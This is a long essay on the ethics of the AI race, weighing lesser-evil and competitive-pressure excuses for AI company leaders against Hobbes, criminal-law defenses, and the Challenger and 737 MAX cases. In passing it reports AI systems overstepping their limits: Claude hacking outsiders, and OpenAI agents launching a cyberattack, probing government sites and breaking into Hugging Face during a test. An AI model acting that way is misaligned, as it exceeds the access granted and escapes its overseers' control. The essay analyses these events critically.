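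The damage adds up if several founders make the same mistake. Suppose three new companies join the race, each expecting a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins and a 30 percent risk if anyone else does. Each gives itself a 25 percent chance of winning and expects the added competition to raise the risk by two points. Each founder sincerely calculates that joining lowers the risk by 1.75 points. If none of the three is more careful than the companies already racing, together they have raised the risk from 30 percent to 36 percent.

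A leader can guard against this by looking for evidence that a rival is better than he thought. Zarkesh cites OpenAI, which recently published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text, with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Frontier companies usually keep these figures private. Zarkesh grants that a pacing system based on this measure might benefit OpenAI commercially, but still considers the disclosure an act of good faith. An honest defender of Anthropic's strategy should therefore lower, at least slightly, his estimates of the danger from OpenAI and of the good that Anthropic does by competing.

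### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026, Amodei defended the strategy against an itemised attack. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, was unhappy with how Anthropic had answered criticism of a leaked draft AI bill. He listed nine things the company had done that fitted badly with its warnings. Amodei replied two days later with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a real commercial cost, as Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out Calvin's list and summarises Amodei's answers:

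| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
| --- | --- |
| An in-house chip team; computing deals worth $500 billion; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for a slower pace |
| Dropping the commitment to pause unilaterally; adding a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | The company needs flexibility |
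| A letter to Congress blaming a misconfiguration for Claude's hacking of outsiders; the comment that "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei's own list began with Anthropic's role in SB 53, a California safety law, when supporting regulation was politically risky. He said the company had argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. He also cited its strict safeguards against biological weapons, its dispute with the US defense department, its support for export controls and its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. The rest were a policy essay, the company's long public risk reports, a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund and the late release of its Mythos models. Anthropic had Mythos in February but let only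 a small group of partners working on cyber defense use it until June, when it made Mythos generally available with stronger cybersecurity safeguards. Amodei thinks the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

The delay is the most impressive item because the company used part of its lead for safety, as a careful front-runner is supposed to. It also suggests that the lead is small. Constantin reports that by October Anthropic was saying the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead left when it matters most. A late release also slows a company's customers more than its own researchers, who can keep using the model internally.

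Amodei argues that his list far outweighs Calvin's, but the two lists can't be compared so directly. His shows that Anthropic will give up money and time for safety, which supports the claim that it is more careful than its rivals. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions involved real sacrifices, though he suspects that other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Calvin's first four items concern acceleration, so calling them ordinary business is a weak answer, because a frontier company's ordinary business is what makes its rivals hurry. It also doesn't matter that these activities began before Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, since he was already estimating a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe in 2023.

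### The promise to pause

Calvin also raised the commitment that Anthropic dropped on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy had defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic replaced this with a more flexible policy, which it presented as keeping what had worked and making the company more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. An appendix, which Anthropic kept in the July 2026 version, sets out commitments that depend on what competitors do.

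Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

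People disagree about whether this broke a promise. An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and that the text had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic staff had never said this in conversations over several years. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the promises when making important decisions. A warning in the text protects a company against the charge of lying, but it is a weaker answer to someone who took a job there because colleagues described the commitment to pause as firm.

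The change is also evidence about the race to the top. Rivals copied the idea of a safety framework, but after more than two years Anthropic judged that too few had accepted constraints like its own, and it loosened its constraints. On its most demanding safety practice, competition seems to have lowered Anthropic's standards more than Anthropic's example raised those of its rivals.

Anthropic's reasoning does follow from the lesser-evil argument, and this reveals a flaw in the argument. In the worked example, a careful company that pauses for good puts the risk back at 30 percent, so pausing looks like a mistake. But suppose the company learns that the danger is far greater than anyone thought, with a risk of 60 percent if it wins and 70 percent if a rival does. Its presence still lowers the total risk from 70 percent to 67.5 percent. By this argument, the company should continue however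 dangerous the technology turns out to be, as long as it is somewhat more careful than its rivals and does little to speed up the race.

Amodei doesn't accept that conclusion. He wrote in November that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". By the February reasoning, stopping would leave the field to the least careful developers at the worst possible time. He could reply that a company must not do certain things to people even to prevent something worse, or that a dramatic halt by the leading company would influence its rivals and governments. Both replies are reasonable, but each also supports stopping well before the company has lost all hope of safety, and Amodei hasn't said what level of risk would make him stop.

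### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short signed attack on the company. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its safety image to court investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

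The signers include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several moral philosophers, among them Jeff McMahan and Christopher Kutz, the author of *Complicity*. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, signed too, as Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, noted. People who disagree this much can't all be objecting to the speed of development. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, identified their common concern as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which is a hostile but recognisable description of the lesser-evil justification. (Hendrycks has advised xAI, and the signer Igor Babuschkin co-founded it. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't answer the charges.)

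Much of the supporting evidence comes from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute points out that Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". In its share offering documents, Anthropic discloses that Claude writes over 90 percent of its own code and warns that the company may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and signed the statement, calls Anthropic the guiltiest AI company.

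A defender of Anthropic has a good reply to the charge of hypocrisy. A boat owner on the overfished lake can honestly campaign for a quota while fishing as hard as the rest, because his restraint alone wouldn't save the stock. Likewise, Anthropic can work on self-improving AI while asking governments to impose a speed limit on everyone, as Amodei has done. Other things being equal, a company that warns the public is also better than one that builds the same systems and says less. The signers don't estimate what the world would look like without Anthropic. Amodei's claim is comparative, so it could be true even if Anthropic is "not a safe company" in absolute terms.

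This reply works only if the boat owner really is campaigning for the quota, so the charge that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills is more damaging than the charge of hypocrisy. Anthropic's record is mixed. The company supported SB 53, but its leaked draft would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei has since written that federal law should mostly leave states free to go further.

Anthropic may also get too much credit for being better than its rivals. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another page from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that observers judge Anthropic by comparison with other AI companies, and that in a normal industry nobody would praise a company for its restraint while it endangered billions of lives. This is a fair warning against admiring Anthropic, but it doesn't refute the justification for joining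 the race, because the tired coach driver can also be justified in driving without being a good driver.

### When the justification would hold

Saunders considers how someone in a race can avoid fooling himself. He defines racing as doing something that would be bad for others and justifying it by saying that it is better for the world if you win than if someone else does. By this definition, anyone who offers the lesser-evil justification is racing, even if he believes he isn't speeding anybody up. Saunders draws on the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the atomic bomb first. Joseph Rotblat resigned once it was clear that Germany wouldn't succeed, but most of his colleagues stayed.

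A company that joins the race needs a real safety advantage and evidence that outsiders can examine. Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence that a system is safe. A detailed safety argument that the scientific community broadly accepts, combined with testing, ranks near the top. Arguments that nobody independent has reviewed rank near the bottom, and "vibes" rank last. Musk's theory that a truth-seeking AI would find people too interesting to kill belongs near the bottom. His company's record doesn't support his case, since its chatbot was calling itself Hitler in July 2025. Anthropic can offer much more evidence, including published research and its risk reports, but none of it comes close to showing whether superintelligence would be safe in Anthropic's hands.

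The company must also add little to the speed of the race. Saunders would want the benefits of imposing a serious risk on others to exceed the harms by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold, because the calculation could easily be wrong. By that standard, the careful company in the worked example would have to add less than 0.4 points of risk, rather than less than 3.75. The leading company would find it very hard to show that it adds so little.

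Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, give another reason to be strict with the leader. They imagine a company that mistreats conscious emulations of human brains and defends this by saying that less ethical rivals would otherwise win. They reply that companies that all reason this way create the competition each of them fears, and that the competition would ease if they all refused to. They add that the front-runner bears a special burden to avoid contributing to such a race. Their case concerns harm to AI systems, but the reasoning also applies to harm to humanity, because a company at the front sets the pace that others try to match. They concede that the argument's being self-fulfilling may not be decisive against it. A company that is alone in rejecting the argument may lose, so the objection is strongest against a leader who hasn't tried to find out whether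 his rivals would slow down too.

Setting a stopping point in advance would fix the flaw that the February change exposed. Saunders wants a company to write down the conditions under which it would leave the race, such as having a comfortable lead or finding that its rivals have become more responsible. The company could stay open but stop making its models more intelligent and work instead on making existing ones more reliable. OpenAI adopted something like this in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. Saunders thinks the clause was mostly unrealistic. The clause also let OpenAI judge whether a rival deserved the help, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to decide that none does.

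Outside checks are necessary because all these judgments favour the person making them. Saunders left OpenAI partly because its chief executive could overrule the safety group that advised on releases. He thinks release decisions should involve, at a minimum, people with no financial stake in the result, and ideally governments and the public. Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself, especially under the direction of the leading company. Anthropic has begun to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. But if they can only observe and report, Amodei still decides whether the risk justifies continuing.

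## Whether competitive pressure excuses racing

In 2015, Dermot Gleeson, the former chairman of Allied Irish Banks, told an Irish parliamentary inquiry why the bank had kept lending heavily before the 2008 crash. He said that if it had stopped, its competitors would have served all its customers within a week, "with glee". In *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, Silver and Garofalo use his testimony to ask whether fierce competition excuses corporate wrongdoing.

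An AI leader who can't show that racing makes the world safer may fall back on a similar plea, that hardly anyone in his position could have resisted. We normally conclude that people who do harm didn't care enough about the victims, and Silver and Garofalo think a good excuse shows that this conclusion is mistaken. Gleeson's own account weakens his plea, though, because he said that stopping would have damaged the bank less than the crash did.

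### Hobbes on becoming prey

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this excuse in *Leviathan* (1651), which describes a state of nature where no common authority protects people from one another. In chapter 15, he argues that someone who behaves well where nobody else does only makes himself "a prey to others". On his view, moral rules exist to keep people safe, so they can't require a person to ruin himself.

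But Hobbes doesn't release anyone from morality altogether. Even in the state of nature, a person must want peace, and he must keep the rules once he has enough security that others will keep them too. If the other side has carried out its part of an agreement, he must carry out his. Hobbes would therefore excuse a leader who won't slow down alone, but not one who would refuse to slow down with everyone else.

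In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk all said within a few days of each other that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Hobbes would not have counted these statements as security, because he thought promises were worth little without a power to enforce them. But they give each leader a reason to find out whether the others mean it. Altman took a step toward this by saying that OpenAI would match the access Anthropic gives outside evaluators. A leader who turned down a slowdown that outsiders could verify could no longer use Hobbes's argument to excuse racing.

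It is also unclear what racing protects. A person who strikes first in the state of nature may save his own life, whereas a leader who races may save his company but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would kill him too. Racing does not raise that risk if his AI is safer than the alternative, but then he is relying on the lesser-evil justification again.

Kavka (1983), in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right*, applied Hobbes to business. He thought it was wrong to break a moral rule to gain an advantage over people who keep it, but often permissible to break it to avoid being exploited by people who had already broken it. In one example, two rivals are stuck in an elevator, each pointing a loaded gun at the other. Each may keep his gun up while the other does. Kavka then fills the elevator with children who could die in a shootout, and finds it highly debatable whether the men may still point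 their guns. The AI race resembles the second case, because most of the people it endangers aren't competing in it.

Kavka's other restrictions affect some leaders more than others. One is that a firm can't plead self-defense if it is so large or diversified that its rivals' misconduct doesn't threaten its survival. The plea is therefore weak for Hassabis, whose company's parent earns most of its money from advertising, and stronger for Altman and Amodei, whose companies depend on their models. Kavka also places a special responsibility on the leading firms in an industry, because others are more likely to copy them. OpenAI and Anthropic have this responsibility even though they are vulnerable to their rivals.

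Silver and Garofalo doubt that any individual leader can use Hobbes's excuse. Competition may destroy a firm, but its managers generally live under a government that protects their basic interests even if the firm fails. The founder of a failed AI company would still be rich and employable. Kavka might reply that a founder may stand to lose his life's work, but Silver and Garofalo think this stretches the idea of a vital interest too far. They allow that the firm itself might have an excuse if its survival matters morally in its own right, though few philosophers believe it does. Even then, the excuse would not cover the people who carry out the firm's policies.

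The public may not be entitled to blame firms for misconduct, because it set up the market that pushes them toward it and benefits from the result. Governments and investors should take this objection seriously. It has less force against people who opposed the race from the beginning, and the hypocrisy of some critics doesn't make a leader innocent.

### When everyone is doing it

The ethicist Ronald Green thought that "everyone's doing it" could sometimes justify conduct in business. His *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991) proposed five conditions for deciding when it does. The philosopher Richard De George criticised Green's view in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), pointing out that children try the same argument on their parents without success. Green's conditions concern justification, but they also help measure how far competitive pressure can reduce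 blame.

Competitive pressure excuses racing only if holding back would unavoidably cause the leader serious harm. Green counts going out of business as serious harm, provided that every way of avoiding it would be just as bad or worse. A company that could survive for a year on revenue from its existing models doesn't meet this condition. A company with enormous computing bills might, although its leader signed the contracts that created them.

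Competitive pressure excuses joining in only if doing so does not directly harm others as badly as holding back would harm the person himself. A salesman who exaggerates as much as his rivals do might meet this condition, but a leader who thinks his company noticeably raises the chance of human extinction clearly does not.

Joining in must also not encourage others to behave as badly or worse. Green asks what would happen if everyone knew that people in this position were allowed to act this way. If every AI company may race whenever its rivals do, every company has permission to race all the time. A small company that nobody imitates does little direct damage by racing, but it still relies on that rule.

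Another condition is that holding back would not lead others to do the same. This depends on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. After three of the four leaders called for a slowdown, none of them could simply assume that the others would ignore his example.

Finally, Green considers cases in which holding back would unavoidably harm other people. His example is the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose members often argued that cooperating would prevent even worse suffering. Green accepts the argument's logic but says its factual assumptions usually proved tragically wrong. AI leaders face nothing like that pressure, but those who race because they consider it the lesser evil also rely on a prediction of what would happen if they refused.

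Some philosophers think competitive pressure counts for less than Green allows. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Hughes considers an honest business whose competitors save money by breaking the law. He grants that the competition is unfair and that the business may fail. But he argues that its owner must still obey laws that settle who may use which property and money, including tax laws, even though what they forbid would not be wrong if the laws didn't exist. Hughes limits this argument to certain laws, and most of what AI companies do is legal. Still, if a business owner must let his business fail rather than cheat on his taxes, it is hard to see why a chief executive may endanger strangers' lives to save his company.

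### Duress and necessity

Criminal defendants who say they had no choice may plead duress, meaning that another person's threats forced them to commit the crime, or necessity, meaning that they committed it to prevent something worse. Criminal law doesn't settle moral questions, but it shows what people have been willing to accept as an excuse.

Competition falls well short of duress in most American law. The New York State Senate's *Section 40.00 Duress* requires that the defendant faced unlawful physical force, or the threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. A rival who releases a better model uses no force and breaks no law. Australia's federal code covers threats of any kind, according to guidance from its Attorney-General's Department, so in principle a threat to someone's livelihood could count. But the defendant must have had no reasonable way to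 make the threat ineffective, and the crime must have been a reasonable response to it.

The best argument for the leaders is that duress can excuse people who do more harm than they avoid. A prisoner who gives up his friends' names under torture may cause several deaths to spare himself pain, and few people would blame him. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-231* explains that the law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. Perhaps most people would race in Altman's job. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants chose the unsafe option more than half the time, with only a few pounds at stake.

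But those participants endangered only their own winnings. Leaders of AI companies also sought their jobs, and people who volunteer for a hard job have to put up with the pressure that normally comes with it. A firefighter who refuses to enter a burning building can't excuse himself by saying that most people would be too scared to go in.

A plea of necessity requires comparing the harm done with the harm avoided. In 1948, an American court at Nuremberg considered such a plea from Alfried Krupp and other directors of his arms firm, who had used forced labour, including concentration camp prisoners. They said that government production quotas had left them no choice. No AI leader has done anything comparable, and market pressure is less frightening than the Nazi state, but the judgment sets out what business leaders must show when they plead necessity.

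According to a United Nations series of law reports, to be excused, the defendants in *United States v Krupp* (1948) had to have acted to avoid a serious and irreparable evil, with no other adequate means of escape, and their response could not be disproportionate to that evil. The judges concluded that if they had refused, Krupp would probably have lost his plant and the others their posts at worst. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal record, the judges also found that even if the directors had feared being sent to a concentration camp, they would have been no worse off there than their victims, who were far more numerous.

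The same comparison counts heavily against a leader who races. Suppose that slowing down would give a company with 5,000 employees a 50 percent chance of failing, or 2,500 expected job losses, and that racing would add a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of human extinction, or eight million expected deaths. Racing would then cause 3,200 expected deaths for each job it was expected to save. Even if losing a job were as bad as dying, racing would be disproportionate unless it added less than about one in three million to the risk of extinction.

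The judges also asked whether the pressure had made the defendants do something they would not otherwise have done, and decided that it hadn't, because the Krupp firm had been eager for forced labour. In an earlier case against the industrialist Friedrich Flick, another court had accepted a defence of necessity for much of his conduct, but not where his own managers had sought a larger production quota. The same distinction should apply to AI leaders. Competition may partly excuse a company for matching a rival's release, but not for starting a project that no rival has begun.

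Motives for racing are often mixed. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, recounts that someone asked a senior employee of an AI start-up why he helped to build a technology that he gave a 50 percent chance of ending life as we know it. He replied that in the meantime, "I get to have a nice house and car." This is one anecdote about an employee, but the motive he gave was a reward, not a threat. A leader who would want to build superintelligence even without competitors isn't acting under compulsion.

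The Krupp defendants also contradicted themselves by claiming that they could not disobey orders while taking credit for having disobeyed them to help their victims. An AI leader who claims that competition left him no choice risks the same contradiction. Amodei's list of nine safety decisions that required sacrifices is good evidence that Anthropic takes care, but it is also evidence that the company has room to make sacrifices. Amodei mostly offers a justification rather than an excuse, so the list would count against him only if he claimed that he had no choice.

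Courts are especially reluctant to excuse people who save themselves at a stranger's expense. In 1884, an English court convicted two sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy while they were starving in an open boat. The Crown then reduced their death sentences to six months in prison. That outcome seems about right for an excuse, since what they did was still wrong but most people would pity them. AI leaders have a much weaker claim to pity because slowing down would not threaten their lives.

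### Pressure that the leaders helped to create

A man who joins an armed gang has a weak excuse if the gang later threatens him into a robbery. New York denies the duress defense to anyone who intentionally or recklessly got into a situation where duress was probable. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *§702-231 Duress*, carelessly getting into such a situation is enough to rule out the defense for crimes that can be committed through carelessness.

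On that principle, Musk has the weakest excuse, since he helped start two of the competitors, the second within months of calling for a pause. Altman also expected a race when he proposed OpenAI as an alternative to Google, and Amodei knew from his time at OpenAI what kind of race Anthropic was entering. Hassabis has the strongest claim that the race developed after he began, since he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, when few people took its goal seriously.

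Someone who helped create the pressure may still have some excuse. A founder who had good reason to think his company would make AI safer wasn't reckless to join the race, even if he turned out to be wrong. The race may also have become much fiercer than he could have predicted. If he was reckless to join, it may be more accurate to blame him for that decision than to deny that he is under pressure now.

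Leaders can keep adding to the pressure long after they found a company. Selling shares to the public brings in more investors who expect growth, as Anthropic did in November 2026, two months after Amodei called for a slower pace. Lobbying against regulation keeps the pressure high for everyone. Axios reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. The philosopher Joseph Heath, whose view Silver and Garofalo discuss, would excuse a firm only if it had lobbied for rules that would have prevented the wrongdoing. If Bores is right, OpenAI has worked against such rules.

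### Whether the leaders really have no choice

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence against the claim that companies have no choice but to race. In the summer it paused some training after a serious security incident, as ABC News reported on 18 August (*OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). In September it stopped training its latest models after further incidents. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

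The first pause did not visibly ruin OpenAI. On 3 September, about two weeks after news of the pause, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which admirers called a generational leap. Five days later it announced that an even stronger model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. It also said it would put off going public that year while it continued its safety work. If investors had been forcing Altman to race, he could hardly have delayed one of the largest share sales in history.

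These facts are limited evidence. The pauses covered only some of OpenAI's work, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to look careful after losing control of its own agents. It is also near the front, so it can more easily stop for a short time than a weaker rival can. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the security improvements OpenAI made after the first incident proved insufficient, so the first pause may have been too short.

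The Associated Press observed in September that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that they don't because of competition, the White House's support for speed and, at the time, the prospect of record-breaking share sales. Each of these gives the companies something to lose by slowing down, but none makes it impossible. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation, or for an exemption from competition law, before dealing with safety. A leader who says he has no choice usually means that he dislikes the consequences of the alternative. Sometimes those consequences are too severe to expect anyone to accept, but he has to say what they are.

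### "The Chinese won't pause"

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent justified refusing to pause by saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". This is the most serious version of the argument from pressure. An authoritarian government with far better AI than anyone else might be able to dominate the world, and that would be hard to undo. A government has a duty to protect its citizens from foreign powers, and if the United States slows down and China doesn't, there is no world government to protect Americans. Hobbes himself used relations between countries as an example of the state of nature.

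But Hobbes also requires governments to seek peace when others are willing. Condon reports that in September 2026 President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI and to coordinate on safety. Afterwards Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot". A large lead is a reason to think that the US could safely slow down somewhat. Suppose that it is $L$ months ahead, that both countries have been advancing at the same speed, and that the US slows to a fraction $f$ of that speed. China then catches up after

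$$t = \frac{L}{1-f}\ \text{months}.$$

If the US had a six-month lead, a complete halt would use it up in six months, but slowing by a quarter would keep the US ahead for two years. Amodei similarly argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage.

The formula leaves out important considerations. If AI systems soon begin to improve themselves rapidly, even a small lead could become decisive, and losing it could be disastrous. But Chinese companies learn from American models, so slower American progress would probably slow them too. The lead may also be smaller than Trump suggested, given how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos.

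In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said that the chief executives of AI companies are desperate for something to defuse the race but wrong to think that nothing could. He said the race could not continue at anything like its current pace without huge numbers of advanced chips and the energy to run them. Very few companies can make such chips, which gives governments a practical place to intervene. Smuggling and China's growing chip industry make this harder, and the US would have to accept limits on its own data centres as well. Krueger's proposal doesn't prove that an agreement would work, but it does show that "China won't pause" is a prediction about what governments will do, and governments can change their policies.

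Even if the argument excuses the US government, it doesn't automatically excuse an American company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete mainly with one another. If one slowed down for six months, the US would still have the other two, so fear of China can't explain why each must keep up with its American rivals. American companies also have a common government, which Hobbes thought countries lacked, and it could hold them all to the same limit.

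Company leaders have no authority to decide how much danger a nation's people should accept for its security. The Krupp defendants also pleaded a national emergency, but the judges rejected the idea that a hard-pressed country may break the laws of war, as an excerpt published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) shows. If the US government legally ordered a company to train at full speed, its leader would have a real excuse for obeying, though he could still object in public or resign. Bessent gave no such order, and a leader who agrees with his opinion about what the country could safely do remains responsible for acting on it.

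## What engineering ethics demands

Engineers' professional codes set out what they must do when an employer's push for speed conflicts with safety. The codes offer a way to judge an AI leader that doesn't rely on the leader's own estimates or good intentions. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, opens its code with the duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Members of IEEE, a worldwide association that grew out of electrical engineering, promise the same thing in the same words. The Association for Computing Machinery's code for programmers and computer scientists (ACM, 2018) makes the public good "the paramount consideration".

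"Paramount" means that engineers may not trade the public's safety for a client's profit or schedule. They may still create some risk, since any bridge could fall down. None of the three codes makes an exception for an engineer whose competitors are less careful.

### Four duties

| Duty | Clause | What it would mean for the head of an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse unsafe approval | If a client insists on substandard plans, engineers must "notify the proper authorities and withdraw from further service" (NSPE) | Not approving a training run or release that he can't defend as safe |
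| Inform the people at risk | "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public" (IEEE) | Publishing dangerous test results, including those of unreleased models |
| Escalate | An engineer whose warning about danger to life goes unheeded must tell the employer and "such other authority as may be appropriate" (NSPE) | Taking serious warnings to the board and the government, and letting staff do so |
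| Disclose limits | "full disclosure of all pertinent system capabilities, limitations, and potential problems" (ACM) | Admitting what the company can't yet monitor or control |

The ACM code comes closest to describing frontier AI, and it calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must keep reassessing them as people use it, "or it should not be deployed". A rule about deployment is too narrow for today's models, because OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release. A leader who takes the clause seriously has to apply it to training and testing too.

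The codes also generally require engineers to get consent before revealing an employer's confidential information, and the ACM code lets them pass on evidence of wrongdoing only to appropriate authorities. The codes therefore give stronger support to an employee who takes documents to a regulator than to one who posts them online.

A leader who joined the race as the lesser evil might reply that he competes because he holds public safety paramount. The ACM code gives this argument limited support, since it allows departures from best practice for "a compelling ethical reason". The stricter NSPE code lets its members approve only work that meets the applicable standards. An engineer who approves a substandard bridge because someone else would have approved a weaker one has broken that rule.

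### Challenger and the management hat

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster against hot gas, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to seal. The lowest seal temperature at any earlier launch had been 53°F, and the forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to confer. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his "management hat". Lund gave way, and Thiokol recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

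The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated, concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer". It treated this as an explanation for a bad decision, not as an excuse. It also criticised NASA for trying to fly more often than its resources allowed. The House science committee went further in its report that October, accepting that Congress and the White House had helped create the pressure. The commission and the committee both held the people who applied the pressure responsible, without absolving those who gave in.

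Lund's testimony shows that the pressure reversed the burden of proof. He told the commission that in earlier reviews Thiokol had needed to show that it was ready to fly, but that night it had to prove that it wasn't. Thiokol couldn't prove this because it had too little data. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against the launch, admitted that he could not quantify the danger and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". A chief executive does the same when he requires his safety staff to prove that a model is dangerous before he will delay it.

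The NASA officials who gave the final go-ahead never heard about the engineers' objection, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had. AI leaders can no longer plead ignorance as those officials could, because their senior scientists publish their warnings.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the launch recommendation, so his boss in Utah signed it instead. This is a discouraging example of replaceability, since McDonald's refusal didn't delay the launch. But when he later told the commission about the objections, he was more credible because he hadn't approved the launch himself.

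### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Within weeks Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, rather than develop a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings from that sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

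The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had been under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo, and traced particular choices to that pressure. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots moving from the older 737 needed simulator training. In 2013 employees discussed presenting MCAS as an extension of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. A Boeing test pilot had already taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds.

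Rivalry with Airbus explains why Boeing wanted a competitive plane quickly, but not why the MCAS software relied on only one sensor or why Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. After the crashes, Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and recommended simulator training, so both precautions had been possible. A leader who cites competitive pressure as a defense therefore has to show how it led to the decision he is defending. Competition may explain why OpenAI trains very large models, but it hardly explains why the company ran a cybersecurity test without monitoring tools it already had.

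Others besides Boeing contributed to the crashes. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors in the Lion Air accident, including a badly calibrated sensor and the crew's response. The House committee also blamed weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, but it didn't excuse Boeing on either ground.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, testified that he had urged his superiors in 2018 to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. He told the head of the programme that the armed forces had stopped operations over smaller problems. By Pierson's account, the programme head replied that the military didn't have to make a profit. Investigators have not blamed the crashes on factory errors, but the reply traded safety for profit, which the word "paramount" rules out. That trade was also bad business, because the crashes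 grounded the MAX for 20 months, cost Boeing about $20 billion and led shareholders to sue its directors.

### One in a billion and one in ten

In both aviation and nuclear power, regulators have put numbers on how safe is safe enough. It is tempting to set those numbers beside the leaders' estimates for AI:

| | Airliners | US nuclear reactors | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figure | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 25 percent (Amodei); 20 percent (Musk) |
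| Period | Per flight hour, for each type of catastrophic failure | Per reactor per year | None stated |
| Outcome | Usually the loss of the plane and most people on board | Damage to the core, which may harm nobody outside | Disaster on the scale of civilisation, or human annihilation |
| Basis | Engineering analysis, tests and records of past failures | Models of how accidents unfold, and equipment data | Personal judgment |
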